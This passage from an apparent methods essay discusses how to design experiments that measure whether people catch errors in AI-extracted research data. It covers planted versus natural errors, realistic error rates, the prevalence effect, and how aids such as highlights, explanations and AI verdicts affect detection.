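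The control group needs to see the whole row, because answers can contradict each other. In the CSIRO materials, both the right and the wrong version of the recommended actions mention the Cairngorms. A participant who knows that these mountains are in Scotland could tell from the table alone that "Alberta, Canada" is wrong. The wrong list of threats has a similar problem, since feeding predators is an unlikely remedy for logging, road traffic and feral pigs.

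Research on automatic error detectors shows how flawed a test can be without such a control. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined collections of right and wrong answers that other researchers use to test detectors, applying a crude method that compares only the words in the right and wrong answers. On HaluEval, a popular collection with wrong answers written by ChatGPT, the method scored 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On two collections in which models had answered freely, it scored about 0.5. This suggests that a model asked for wrong answers may write them in a recognisably different way. People would not necessarily find HaluEval's errors as obvious, though, because a checker sees only one version of an answer, while the method had both to compare.

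The experimenter should also report detection separately for each wrong answer. An average of 60% could mean that people catch each error about 60% of the time, or that nearly everyone catches the wrong country and hardly anyone catches the wrong percentages. The two cases need different remedies. Irons and colleagues report only an average for each group. If they spread the wrong answers evenly, about 16 people in each group saw each one. Separate rates would therefore have been rough, but they would still have revealed any error that everybody caught or everybody missed.

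The statistical analysis should also account for differences between items. Fifty judgments of one planted error contain less information about errors in general than one judgment each of fifty errors. In the manuscript study with the changed speed-up, the researchers grouped the judgments by error, with 145 errors in all.

### Do injected errors resemble natural ones?

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tests hallucination detectors with injected errors because they are cheaper and more predictable than natural ones, though less realistic. In *Mycelium*, a review of tests for hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) write that synthetic errors let researchers choose the types of error and balance their numbers, but may carry traces of how they were made. Good performance on them therefore "does not necessarily transfer" to the errors that models make by themselves.

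For data extraction, the study by Simmons and colleagues gives some idea of what natural errors look like. They used LLaMa 3-70B, a language model from Meta, to extract 173 answers from 24 public health studies. Leaving aside six cases where the article didn't state the information, 95 answers had something wrong with them:

| Natural error | Number | Share of the 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor (slightly misrepresented or incomplete) | 48 | 51% |
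| Major (completely misrepresented) | 37 | 39% |
| Missing (no answer extracted) | 8 | 8% |
| Hallucination (not from anywhere in the article) | 2 | 2% |

The model rarely invented an answer outright, whereas the wrong location, technology and threats in the CSIRO materials for the capercaillie are all inventions. The natural errors also clustered by field. Major errors affected 42% of the answers about outcomes and 46% of those about interventions, but only 8% of those about the setting and none of those about study design. An experimenter who spreads errors evenly over the fields will therefore plant too many wrong countries and too few wrong outcomes. The study was small and the model is now old, and newer models may make fewer and different errors. Still, the study suggests that natural errors typically distort something in the article, so they are more like the wrong main finding in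 the capercaillie materials than the wrong location, Alberta.

Studies of other tasks have found similar mismatches. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) compared errors in real machine-written summaries with the artificial errors then used to train detectors. The mix of error types was clearly different, and detectors trained on the artificial errors did poorly on real ones. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) as arguing that synthetic errors in machine translation differ fundamentally from real hallucinations. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found that made-up citations that occurred naturally usually had several defects at once, whereas those the researchers made by altering a genuine reference rarely did. Extra defects give a checker more chances to notice something, so a minimal edit can be harder to catch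 than a natural error.

Other results are more encouraging. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on hallucinations injected into peer reviews, then ran it on 1,161 authentic reviews in which the researchers had identified 20 genuine hallucinations. The detector found all 20, but its false positive rate of 22.1% would mean about 250 false alarms, which weakens the result. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) directly compared injected errors with a model's own. The injected errors included nearly all of the mistakes found in 100 of the model's faulty multiplications. Such a match is much easier to achieve in arithmetic, where two wrong steps can be identical, than in a summary of a study's main finding.

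There is also no single set of natural errors to imitate. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) found that the mix of errors varied from model to model, and even between two research teams that had labelled the same summaries under different schemes.

These comparisons all involve automatic detectors or the errors themselves, so they don't establish whether people catch injected errors more or less easily than natural ones. Until somebody tests that, a detection rate for injected errors is an estimate for those errors only, and it is mainly useful for comparing groups of checkers who face the same ones.

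An experimenter can get closer to natural errors by making the model more likely to fail. Belikova and Rykov call such errors *semi-natural* and mention a dataset whose makers withheld the text a model needed to answer questions. For extraction, one could remove the tables from an article, run the model and keep its wrong answers. The model would have made these mistakes itself, but the set would contain too many of the kind that missing tables cause.

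Better still, the experimenter can collect natural errors from earlier extractions and mix them with injected errors in the same fields. An experiment on a reading aid called Traceable Text collected real GPT-4 hallucinations. If checkers catch natural and injected errors about equally often, the injected errors are a reasonable stand-in for the extraction model's mistakes, though not for the output of a model trained to persuade. If they catch far more of the injected errors, the experiment overstates how well people check.

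## Setting the share of wrong answers

Once every answer has a right and a wrong version, the experimenter has to decide what share of the answers each checker sees will be wrong. Irons and colleagues chose 30%. One option is to match the error rate of real extraction tools, but published estimates of that rate range from 0% to more than 70%.

### How often extraction tools are wrong

*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test of Nested Knowledge, a commercial platform for systematic reviews. The platform extracted data from articles on the economic burden of pancreatic cancer, and a reviewer compared the results with a table that people had filled in for an earlier review. On average, 73% of the answers were correct, 13% incorrect, 8% missing and 5% incomplete. The platform got 25% of the answers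 about costs wrong, compared with 9% of those about patient characteristics.

Two other 2026 papers scored the same answers by different rules and reported very different shares of wrong answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, filled 22 fields from 91 articles on AI in brain imaging, with their reasoning modes off. The team accepted an answer only if it matched the experts' entry exactly, apart from standard abbreviations and number formats, and by that rule 44% to 54% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) scored the answers by meaning, and the range fell to 17% to 20%. In the field for the article's main performance result,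 none of the models' answers matched exactly, although the models had found the right result in about 90% of the articles.

GPT-5.2 did better in a smaller study, this time with its reasoning set to high. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, gave it and Gemini 3 Pro eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients, with 48 fields each. They graded an answer as partially correct if, for example, it gave the right average but left out the range. From their table one can work out that GPT-5.2 was incorrect in 6.5% of the fields and partially correct in another 8.1%. The figures for Gemini are 5.5% and 9.6%. (According to the abstract, at least one of the two models was fully correct in 95.1% of the fields, but the categories in the table add up to only 88.3%.)

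Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues tested Elicit and GPT-4o on three fields from 30 articles (*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, 2025). Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues tested Elicit on seven fields from 20 trials (*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, 2025).

The table below gives two error rates for each study. The strict rate counts every answer that did not fully match the answer key as an error. The lenient rate does not count answers that were only missing or incomplete, or, in the brain-imaging study, only worded differently.

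| Study | System | Lenient count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues | Nested Knowledge | 13% | 27% |
| Sanlier and colleagues | Four models | 17–20% | 44–54% |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 15% |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 5% | 15% |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | Elicit | 4% | 11% |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3% | 16% |
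| Bianchi and colleagues | Elicit | 4% | 50% |

The choice of fields matters about as much as the scoring rule. Sulaimanov and colleagues found that 89% to 93% of answers were exact matches for simple categories such as the year of publication, but only 3% to 16% for fields that required judgment or several parts of the article. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on trials of sepsis treatment and found errors in 8% to 18% of background fields and 19% to 72% of outcome fields. Their scoring rule was also more lenient for background fields, where an answer with about 80% of the information counted as error-free. Most outcome errors were missing data.

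At the other extreme, a recent trial reported perfect extraction by OpenAI's o3 model. In a published reply, *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"* (Challener and O’Horo, 2026), two doctors objected that the model could have filled in every field from the abstracts and that none of the fields required numerical results.

The lenient count is better suited to an experiment with injected errors, because most injected errors are false statements. Every figure in that column is below 30%, and most are far below. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so current models may well make even fewer mistakes.

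The share of wrong answers also depends on which answers people check. In the brain-imaging study, when all four models gave the same answer, it was wrong in meaning 4.7% of the time. When only three agreed, their shared answer was wrong 27% of the time. If a team accepts unanimous answers unchecked and sends the rest to its staff, the staff could see roughly the same share of wrong answers as the CSIRO participants did. The share would be much lower if staff checked every answer.

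### Why people miss rare errors

In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. This suggests that people checking answers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so results from an experiment with 30% wrong answers may not apply as well to a table with 3%.

In the classic demonstration, a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched artificial images of baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later study, reports that they missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that radiologists and airport security staff show the same effect despite their training.

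Researchers have proposed several causes, which may all contribute:

- People who expect a target to be absent may need more evidence before they report one.
- They may also give up the search sooner. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, note that people are quicker to answer "absent" when targets are rare. As the title suggests, they also consider whether having seen a target recently makes the next one easier to find.
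- After pressing the same button many times, people may press it again out of habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as a cause in some circumstances.
- Their attention may drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and blame mind wandering for most of the misses.

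The data-labelling task in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to extraction checking, because people judged one item after another. The paper reanalysed two experiments in which students decided whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. In the first, 39 students worked through blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were cancerous. In the second, 57 students started with blocks at 50% and then moved to blocks at either 10% or 90%.

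In both experiments, students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when these were rarer, and wrongly flagged a larger share of the healthy ones when cancerous cells were common. The paper shows most of the rates only in graphs, but its text describes the extremes. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and when 90% were, they wrongly flagged more than half of the healthy ones.

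Having several people judge each image didn't solve the problem. A majority vote usually beat a single student, but at 10% the majority missed more cancerous cells than the average student did. The arithmetic is simple. If each person is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

This is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. If the majority decides, adding a second or third checker therefore helps only with errors that one checker would catch more than half the time.

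Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app on which users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Users got feedback on the right answer for a third of the images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of those images for some users and in 50% for others. They appeared in 20% of the images without feedback.

When 20% of the cells were cancerous in both the feedback images and the test images, which came without feedback, users missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the test images and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When the share in the feedback images was 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, although the share in the test images was still 20%. The researchers attribute this to the balanced feedback. But the change also raised the share of cancerous cells among all the images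 a user saw from 20% to 30%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the overall mix.

If extraction checking works the same way, an experiment with 30% wrong answers overstates both the share of errors people would catch and the share of right answers they would reject in a table with 3% wrong answers. It is hard to say by how much, because all these experiments used images. A cell in an image can look ambiguous however long someone studies it, but anyone who finds the right sentence in the capercaillie article can see that "Alberta, Canada" is wrong. People checking extractions can still stop looking early, for example when they see a familiar phrase and tick the box without reading the rest of the passage.

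The length of the experiment also matters. The students in the second experiment made 1,120 judgments each, enough to get used to rare targets, while each CSIRO participant made 15. A short experiment with few errors could therefore find no prevalence effect even if the effect is large in people who check tables for weeks.

### The price of realism

The reason to use a high rate anyway is time. Suppose each checker should meet five wrong answers and spends 33 seconds on each judgment, the average for correct judgments in the CSIRO passage group. At the CSIRO rate of pay, $12 an hour, the costs would be:

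| Error rate | Answers needed | Checking time | Pay per checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5.5 minutes | $1.10 |
| 30% | 17 | 9 minutes | $1.87 |
| 10% | 50 | 28 minutes | $5.50 |
| 5% | 100 | 55 minutes | $11.00 |
| 2% | 250 | 2.3 hours | $27.50 |

This leaves out the instructions, the questionnaire and the work of preparing 250 verified answers. People will also be tired after two hours of checking, which makes them harder to compare with those who finished in nine minutes.

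The experimenter can shorten the sessions by showing each person fewer errors and recruiting more people. If 2% of the answers are wrong, a session of 50 answers contains one error. The experimenter can then measure the group's detection rate but not each person's, because each person scores either 0% or 100%.

### How errors change people's reliance on the AI

A checker who notices an error may check the next answer more carefully. Two 2026 experiments tested how people respond to an AI system's track record, though neither involved checking extracted answers.

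Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results and bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

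People bid less when they had seen more failures, averaging $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who cared only about the average payoff and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have lowered their bids more, from $0.45 to $0.35 to $0.25. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may also have doubted their own skill. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but the average bids ($0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones) did not differ significantly.

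Obvious and subtle errors may not affect a checker equally. The participants in this experiment learned about every failure, but a checker who overlooks a subtle error has no reason to become more careful.

In the second study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, and then answered those five again. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer to each question. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group.

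In the first of four experiments, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The last figure is high partly because each student was unsure about the fifth question. In the fourth conversation, when students were more confident, the always-wrong assistant persuaded only 35% of those it disagreed with.

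The assistant's record made little difference to people who received no feedback. Across the experiments, they followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time, compared with 67% and 21% for people who received feedback. The instructions in the first experiment had warned participants that the assistant might be wrong and told them to think critically.

Checkers have an advantage over these students because they can catch wrong answers by reading the source article. But checkers who read too little of it to notice errors are in much the same position as students without feedback, and may keep trusting a system that is often wrong.

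### Telling people the rate and giving feedback

Telling participants the error rate gives them all the same starting point. Otherwise they will guess, and their guesses will depend on their experience with AI. Announcing the rate won't remove the prevalence effect, since the students who missed half the cancerous cells knew before each block how many to expect. It can also create a shortcut, because a checker who knows that exactly 5 of 17 answers are wrong can stop reading after finding the fifth.

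Whether to tell participants the error rate depends on the situation the experiment imitates. People who check a new tool's output seldom know its error rate, so an experimenter imitating that situation should say only that some answers may be wrong. A team that has tested its tool could realistically tell checkers that about one in ten answers is wrong. In both cases, asking participants at the end how many answers they think were wrong is useful. If people in a 10% group guess 30%, the experiment hasn't created the expectation it was meant to test.

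Feedback during the main task is usually a mistake unless the experiment is about feedback, because people learn how reliable the system is faster than they usually would in real work. If people get feedback on practice answers and half of those answers are wrong, they may start the main task expecting many errors, so the practice set should have the same error rate as the main task.

Experimenters sometimes add targets mainly to give people feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to reduce the prevalence effect with seven measures. Only inserting short bursts with many targets and feedback helped people find more rare targets, and it also led to more false alarms.

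### How many errors each person gets, and when

The experimenter can give everyone the same number of errors or decide at random whether each answer is wrong. With 15 answers and a 30% chance of error for each, people would see 4.5 errors on average, but about 1 in 28 would see one or none, and 1 in 20 would see eight or more. In a group of 54, roughly two people would have a meaningless or undefined detection rate, and three would work on a table that was more than half wrong.

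A fixed number of errors per participant avoids this. Thirty per cent of 15 isn't a whole number, so the simplest solution is to give half the participants four errors and the other half five. The number of errors should vary between articles. If every article has one or two wrong answers in five, an attentive participant will notice the pattern and start looking for the error they expect. Natural errors are also uneven. In Vivekanantha and colleagues' knee-surgery study, the share of fields that both models got wrong ranged from 0% to 12.5% between articles.

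The timing of errors matters because people form an impression of the system as they work. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the assistant tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. By that logic, a checker who finds an error in the first three answers should be more careful with the rest than one who starts with ten right answers. If the same error always comes first, the experimenter can't tell whether people caught it because it was easy or because they weren't yet tired.

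The usual solution is to put the errors in a different random order for each person and record the position of each. This requires control over the order of the answers, which the CSIRO team partly left to the participants. An experimenter studying timing should show one answer at a time, or at least log the order in which people judge the answers. A more direct test would be to give one group an obvious error at the start and another group a right answer in its place, then compare how many later errors each group catches.

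### Running at least two rates

An experiment with a single error rate can't show whether the rate affected the result. That requires running the same experiment at two or more rates, with each person assigned to one at random.

Suppose each person checks 40 answers, which takes about 22 minutes at 33 seconds each. In one group 12 answers are wrong (30%), and in the other 4 are (10%). The 4 errors in the low-rate group should also appear in the high-rate group, in the same positions, so that both groups are compared on the same errors. These errors should come in the second half, when people have had time to form an impression of how often the AI is wrong. The experimenter then compares how often each group catches those 4 errors and how often it rejects the answers that are right for both groups. Overall accuracy isn't suitable for this comparison because it changes with the error rate even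 if people check equally well.

If people catch 70% of the shared errors when 30% of the answers are wrong, but only 55% when 10% are wrong, the 70% figure is too optimistic for a tool that is wrong 10% of the time. Even 55% may be too optimistic for a tool that is wrong 2% of the time. If the two groups do equally well, and were large enough to reveal a difference, the share of wrong answers probably matters little between 10% and 30%. That result would still be weak evidence about a share of 2%. A team with the money could add a third group that sees one wrong answer in 50, but each person in it would judge only one error, so the group would have to be much larger than the others.

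## Choosing what the checker sees

Besides the full article, an experimenter can show checkers retrieved passages, highlights or links that connect the answer to its source, an AI explanation, or an AI verdict with a confidence score. These aids can save checkers some work, but they can also make errors harder to notice, in different ways. For example, a checker who would catch a wrong answer with the full article open may accept it after reading a fluent explanation of why it is right.

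Many aids help people when the AI is right but mislead them when it is wrong, so comparisons need to separate the two cases. What counts as the AI being wrong varies between experiments. In some, people check answers that an AI wrote, and their accuracy on the wrong answers is the detection rate. In others, people judge claims with the help of an AI fact-checker, which is wrong when it calls a true claim false or a false claim true. People's accuracy in those cases shows how well they resist a mistaken aid, but it combines missed errors with false alarms.

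### The full article

The full article is the natural baseline for what to show a checker, because it needs no preparation and includes any sentence that would refute a wrong answer. It doesn't reduce the amount of reading, though a checker can search a PDF for a word instead of starting at the top.

Searching the article can hide errors too. Finding an extracted value in the text seems to confirm it, even if the value belongs in a different field, and searching for extracted values can't reveal omissions. One checker may search for a single word while another reads the whole article, so the experimenter should log searches and scrolling as well as judgments.

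Irons and colleagues required little evidence of reading. In the article group, they kept a participant's data for an article if the participant had opened the PDF at least once and spent at least 30 seconds on the article. In the passage and explanation groups, participants had to open the side panel for at least four of the five answers. The difference is reasonable because the same PDF is used to check all five answers, but the article group could have included more people who judged some answers without looking anything up.

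### Retrieved passages

Retrieval software splits the article into paragraphs, ranks them by how well they match the extracted answer, and shows the checker the best few. The checker doesn't have to search the article, but still has to compare the paragraphs with the answer.

BM25, the formula that chose the passages in the CSIRO experiment, compares only words. For each word in the query (the extraction plus the name of its field), a paragraph earns

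points = r × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × L/M)).

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the paragraph, *L* is the paragraph's length, *M* is the average paragraph length, and *k* and *b* are constants the designer chooses. The weight *r* is higher for words that occur in fewer paragraphs, so a place name usually counts for more than "the". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a long paragraph needs more mentions than a short one to get the same points. The software adds up the points for all the words and shows the paragraphs with the highest totals.

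BM25 gives a score of zero to a paragraph that contains none of the search words, even if the checker needs that paragraph. For example, a search for "predators" would miss a paragraph that mentions only pine martens. BM25 also ignores negation, so a sentence saying that the team did not use drones would rank well for "drones".

Irons and colleagues cite an experiment by Butcher and colleagues (2024) in which people worked faster with retrieved passages than with full-text search, but were more likely to miss key information. One reason could be that the passages leave it out. In the experiment reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023; Irons and colleagues cite the 2024 version), Si, Goyal and colleagues retrieved ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim, using a neural network that can match meanings as well as words. For 18.5% of the claims, the paragraphs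 lacked some of the evidence, and people judged those claims less accurately.

An experimenter can do the same calculation before recruiting checkers. Two readers mark the sentences in each article that confirm or refute each answer, then count how often the passages chosen for the checkers include those sentences.

### Links and highlights

A link takes the checker from a phrase in the AI's text to the matching passage in the source. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested links in AI summaries of medical notes. GPT-4 wrote a summary, split it into separate claims, and matched each claim to a passage in the note. The reader saw the summary and the note side by side, and hovering over a claim highlighted the matching passage.

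Twenty people answered questions about the notes, half the time with links and half without. Some summaries contained genuine GPT-4 hallucinations, and experts had verified the others. Each question had five options, and participants had to select all the correct options and no others.

| Measure | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with hallucinations | 70% | 12.5% |
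| Correct answers, verified summaries | 90% | 75% |
| Minutes per question, summaries with hallucinations | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The difference was not statistically significant on verified summaries. It was very large on summaries with hallucinations, probably because the link put the false claim next to the text that contradicted it. A missing link was also a useful clue, since the claim might have no basis in the note.

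The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary checking, because Kambhamettu and colleagues designed the questions so that participants had to notice the disagreement between summary and note to answer correctly. The study was also small, and the 12.5% is 5 correct answers out of 40.

Links can be wrong too, because a language model creates them. Medical experts reviewed 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 loosely matched and 12 incorrect. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that an incorrect link can make an unsupported claim look supported.

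Highlights had a less welcome effect in an experiment reported in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025). HoT stands for "highlighted chain of thought", a method in which a language model repeats the question with the key facts marked, then marks the same facts in its answer. The reader sees the matching facts in colour. In the experiment, 63 students had up to two minutes to judge each of ten AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the answers with highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

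| Measure | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers rejected (detection rate) | 55% | 72% |
| Seconds per answer | 47 | 62 |

The evidence is stronger for the harm than for the benefit. Students varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points. If the two groups were about equal in size, the drop in detection is about 2.6 times its standard error (how much such a difference would typically vary by chance), while the gain on right answers is less than one standard error.

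Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy on real datasets, because language models are usually right. That may be true, but someone who needs a clean dataset could still be worse off with highlights. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 answers are wrong. At the rates in the table, checkers without highlights would reject 191 right answers and accept 28 wrong ones. With highlights, they would reject 140 right answers and accept 45 wrong ones. They would make fewer mistakes in total but leave about 60% more errors in the dataset.

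The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why links helped and highlights hurt. One possible reason is that the hallucinations in the medical summaries disagreed with the source, and the links took people to the passages that showed this. In arithmetic, an answer can copy every number correctly and still combine them wrongly, so highlights show only that the numbers were copied correctly. If so, links should help people catch a wrong percentage in an extraction, but they could make people more likely to miss a value taken from the wrong field, since the linked passage would contain that value.

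### AI explanations

A developer produces an explanation by giving a language model the extracted answer and the article, or passages from it, and asking either why the answer is right or whether it is right. The checker then gets a short text with a conclusion and the reasons for it. But the model may misquote the article or leave out a sentence that contradicts the answer, and a checker who reads only the explanation can't detect either error.

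An early experiment by Si and colleagues compared explanations with passages. It used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model, but few other experiments have tested so many combinations. They assigned 80 crowdworkers to five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a dataset that people had written to fool fact-checkers. GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations from ten retrieved paragraphs and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

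The table shows the share of correct judgments in each group. The columns refer to the ordinary explanation of each claim, which only two of the groups saw.

| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

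Averaged over all the claims, people were about as accurate with explanations as with passages (74% and 73%), and they needed 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others, which suggests that the wrong ones seldom made them suspicious.

When people did overrule a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then listed facts that showed it was true. If newer models contradict themselves less often, checkers will catch fewer wrong explanations this way.

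Adding the passages to the explanation didn't clearly help. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw both were accurate on 43% of claims, compared with 35% for those who saw only the explanation, but the difference was not significant. Accuracy was higher, at 54%, for people who saw only the passages. Reading both took 2.7 minutes per claim, which removed the time saved by reading the explanation alone. This is discouraging for the CSIRO team's proposal to give checkers several kinds of support, but with 16 people per group and four or five wrong explanations each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

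### Verdicts and confidence scores

A verdict takes even less time to read than an explanation, and a confidence score is meant to help the checker decide when to rely on it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested both at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a Gemini model to check sentences from a chatbot's replies to real users. The model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they showed, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

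The model was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and individual people working without it were right 75.1% of the time. Jain and colleagues compared the aids on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the model was right 60.5% of the time, and people working without it did better. The comparison had ten conditions, nine that showed people different parts of the model's output and one that showed none of it. About 72 people took part in each condition, and all of them could do their own research online.

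Here are three of the ten conditions:

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The text of the paper doesn't give the 45%, but it follows from the other figures in the row, since 0.605 × 0.86 + 0.395 × 0.45 is 0.698. The same sum supports the 67.3% for people without help, which comes from the appendix. (A figure caption gives 69.3%, apparently by mistake.)

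Search results with quotations were the only aid that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped people when the model's verdict was right and did not reduce accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts made people even more accurate when the model was right, but far less accurate when it was wrong. Search results without the quotations made no significant difference either way.

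Warnings didn't prevent the harm, even though the tutorial told participants that the fact-checker made mistakes and the display repeated the warning. Showing the model's confidence didn't prevent it either. Confidence never exceeded 62% on these 280 sentences, which is close to chance. Yet when the verdict was wrong, people who saw the verdict and the score without any evidence still did significantly worse than unassisted people. In a separate test, a bonus that doubled participants' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct didn't reduce over-reliance.

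People also took longer per sentence with every aid than without one, and longest with search results alone. The aids gave everyone something extra to read, while people without them could decide how much to look up. An aid is more likely to save time when the alternative is reading a long article, as in the CSIRO study.

Quotations also stopped making a significant difference in a later round. Jain and colleagues recruited from the same pool of participants, who by then had more experience with such tasks. Without help, people judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Seeing the model's full output with its confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The researchers attributed the change to practice, which is plausible, though the two rounds didn't necessarily include the same people. If the researchers are right, an aid that helps in a 17-minute experiment may be useless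 or harmful to someone who checks tables every week.

These results come from the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was lowest, so they don't show that verdicts are always harmful. On the full set, someone who followed every verdict would have been more accurate than the average person working alone. But they would also have accepted every false sentence that the model labeled accurate, which is the kind of mistake a human check is supposed to catch.

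### Explanations for and against

Irons and colleagues suggest contrastive explanations to reduce over-reliance, since checkers who read both sides can't simply adopt the model's conclusion.

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this worked only in part. When the ordinary explanation was wrong, people who saw both sides were right 56% of the time instead of 35%. But when the ordinary explanation was right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. Both differences were significant. The overall effect depends on *w*, the share of ordinary explanations that are wrong. The gain and the loss cancel out when

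0.21w = 0.14(1 − w),

which gives *w* = 0.4. Showing both sides therefore improves overall accuracy only if the ordinary explanations are wrong more than 40% of the time. A team that worries more about accepting errors than about rejecting right answers might accept the trade at a lower rate. But it could also just show the passages, which did about as well as the two-sided explanations when the ordinary explanation was wrong (54%) and somewhat better when it was right (79%).

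Jain and colleagues tested a similar aid they call debate. Participants saw two full outputs from the fact-checker, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They were 64.9% accurate, slightly but not significantly less than people without help. Debate neither helped when the model's main verdict was right nor hurt when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the texts, which were twice as long as those in any other condition. They also note that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

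The participants in Si and colleagues' experiment mostly decided by which argument they found more convincing, but a model can generate a convincing argument for something false. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The text against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, while the text in favour ranked him third and attributed that ranking to the evidence. A reader without the source can't tell which ranking is correct.

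Sometimes GPT-3.5 failed to argue for the wrong side and gave the same verdict in both texts, and people sensibly took the agreement as a sign that the verdict was right. The aid worked in those cases because the model didn't follow the researchers' instructions, so a model that is better at arguing for false claims would make the aid less useful.

Another way to stop people from simply adopting one answer is to show them the model's two most likely answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using GPT-5-mini, which wrote a short explanation for each answer. The main comparison used 122 questions, drawn from eight benchmarks, on which the model had low confidence in its answer. People answered 28.4% of them correctly without help and 38.3% with the two suggestions, about the same as the model alone (37.7%). Their accuracy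 rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter standard in the DeepMind study, because people did no worse with the suggestions than without them. The result shows that a second suggestion is not enough to make people good at correcting the model. Participants tended to fixate on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Experimenters who try this with extractions should therefore randomise the order, so that "Alberta" comes before "Scotland" for half of the participants.

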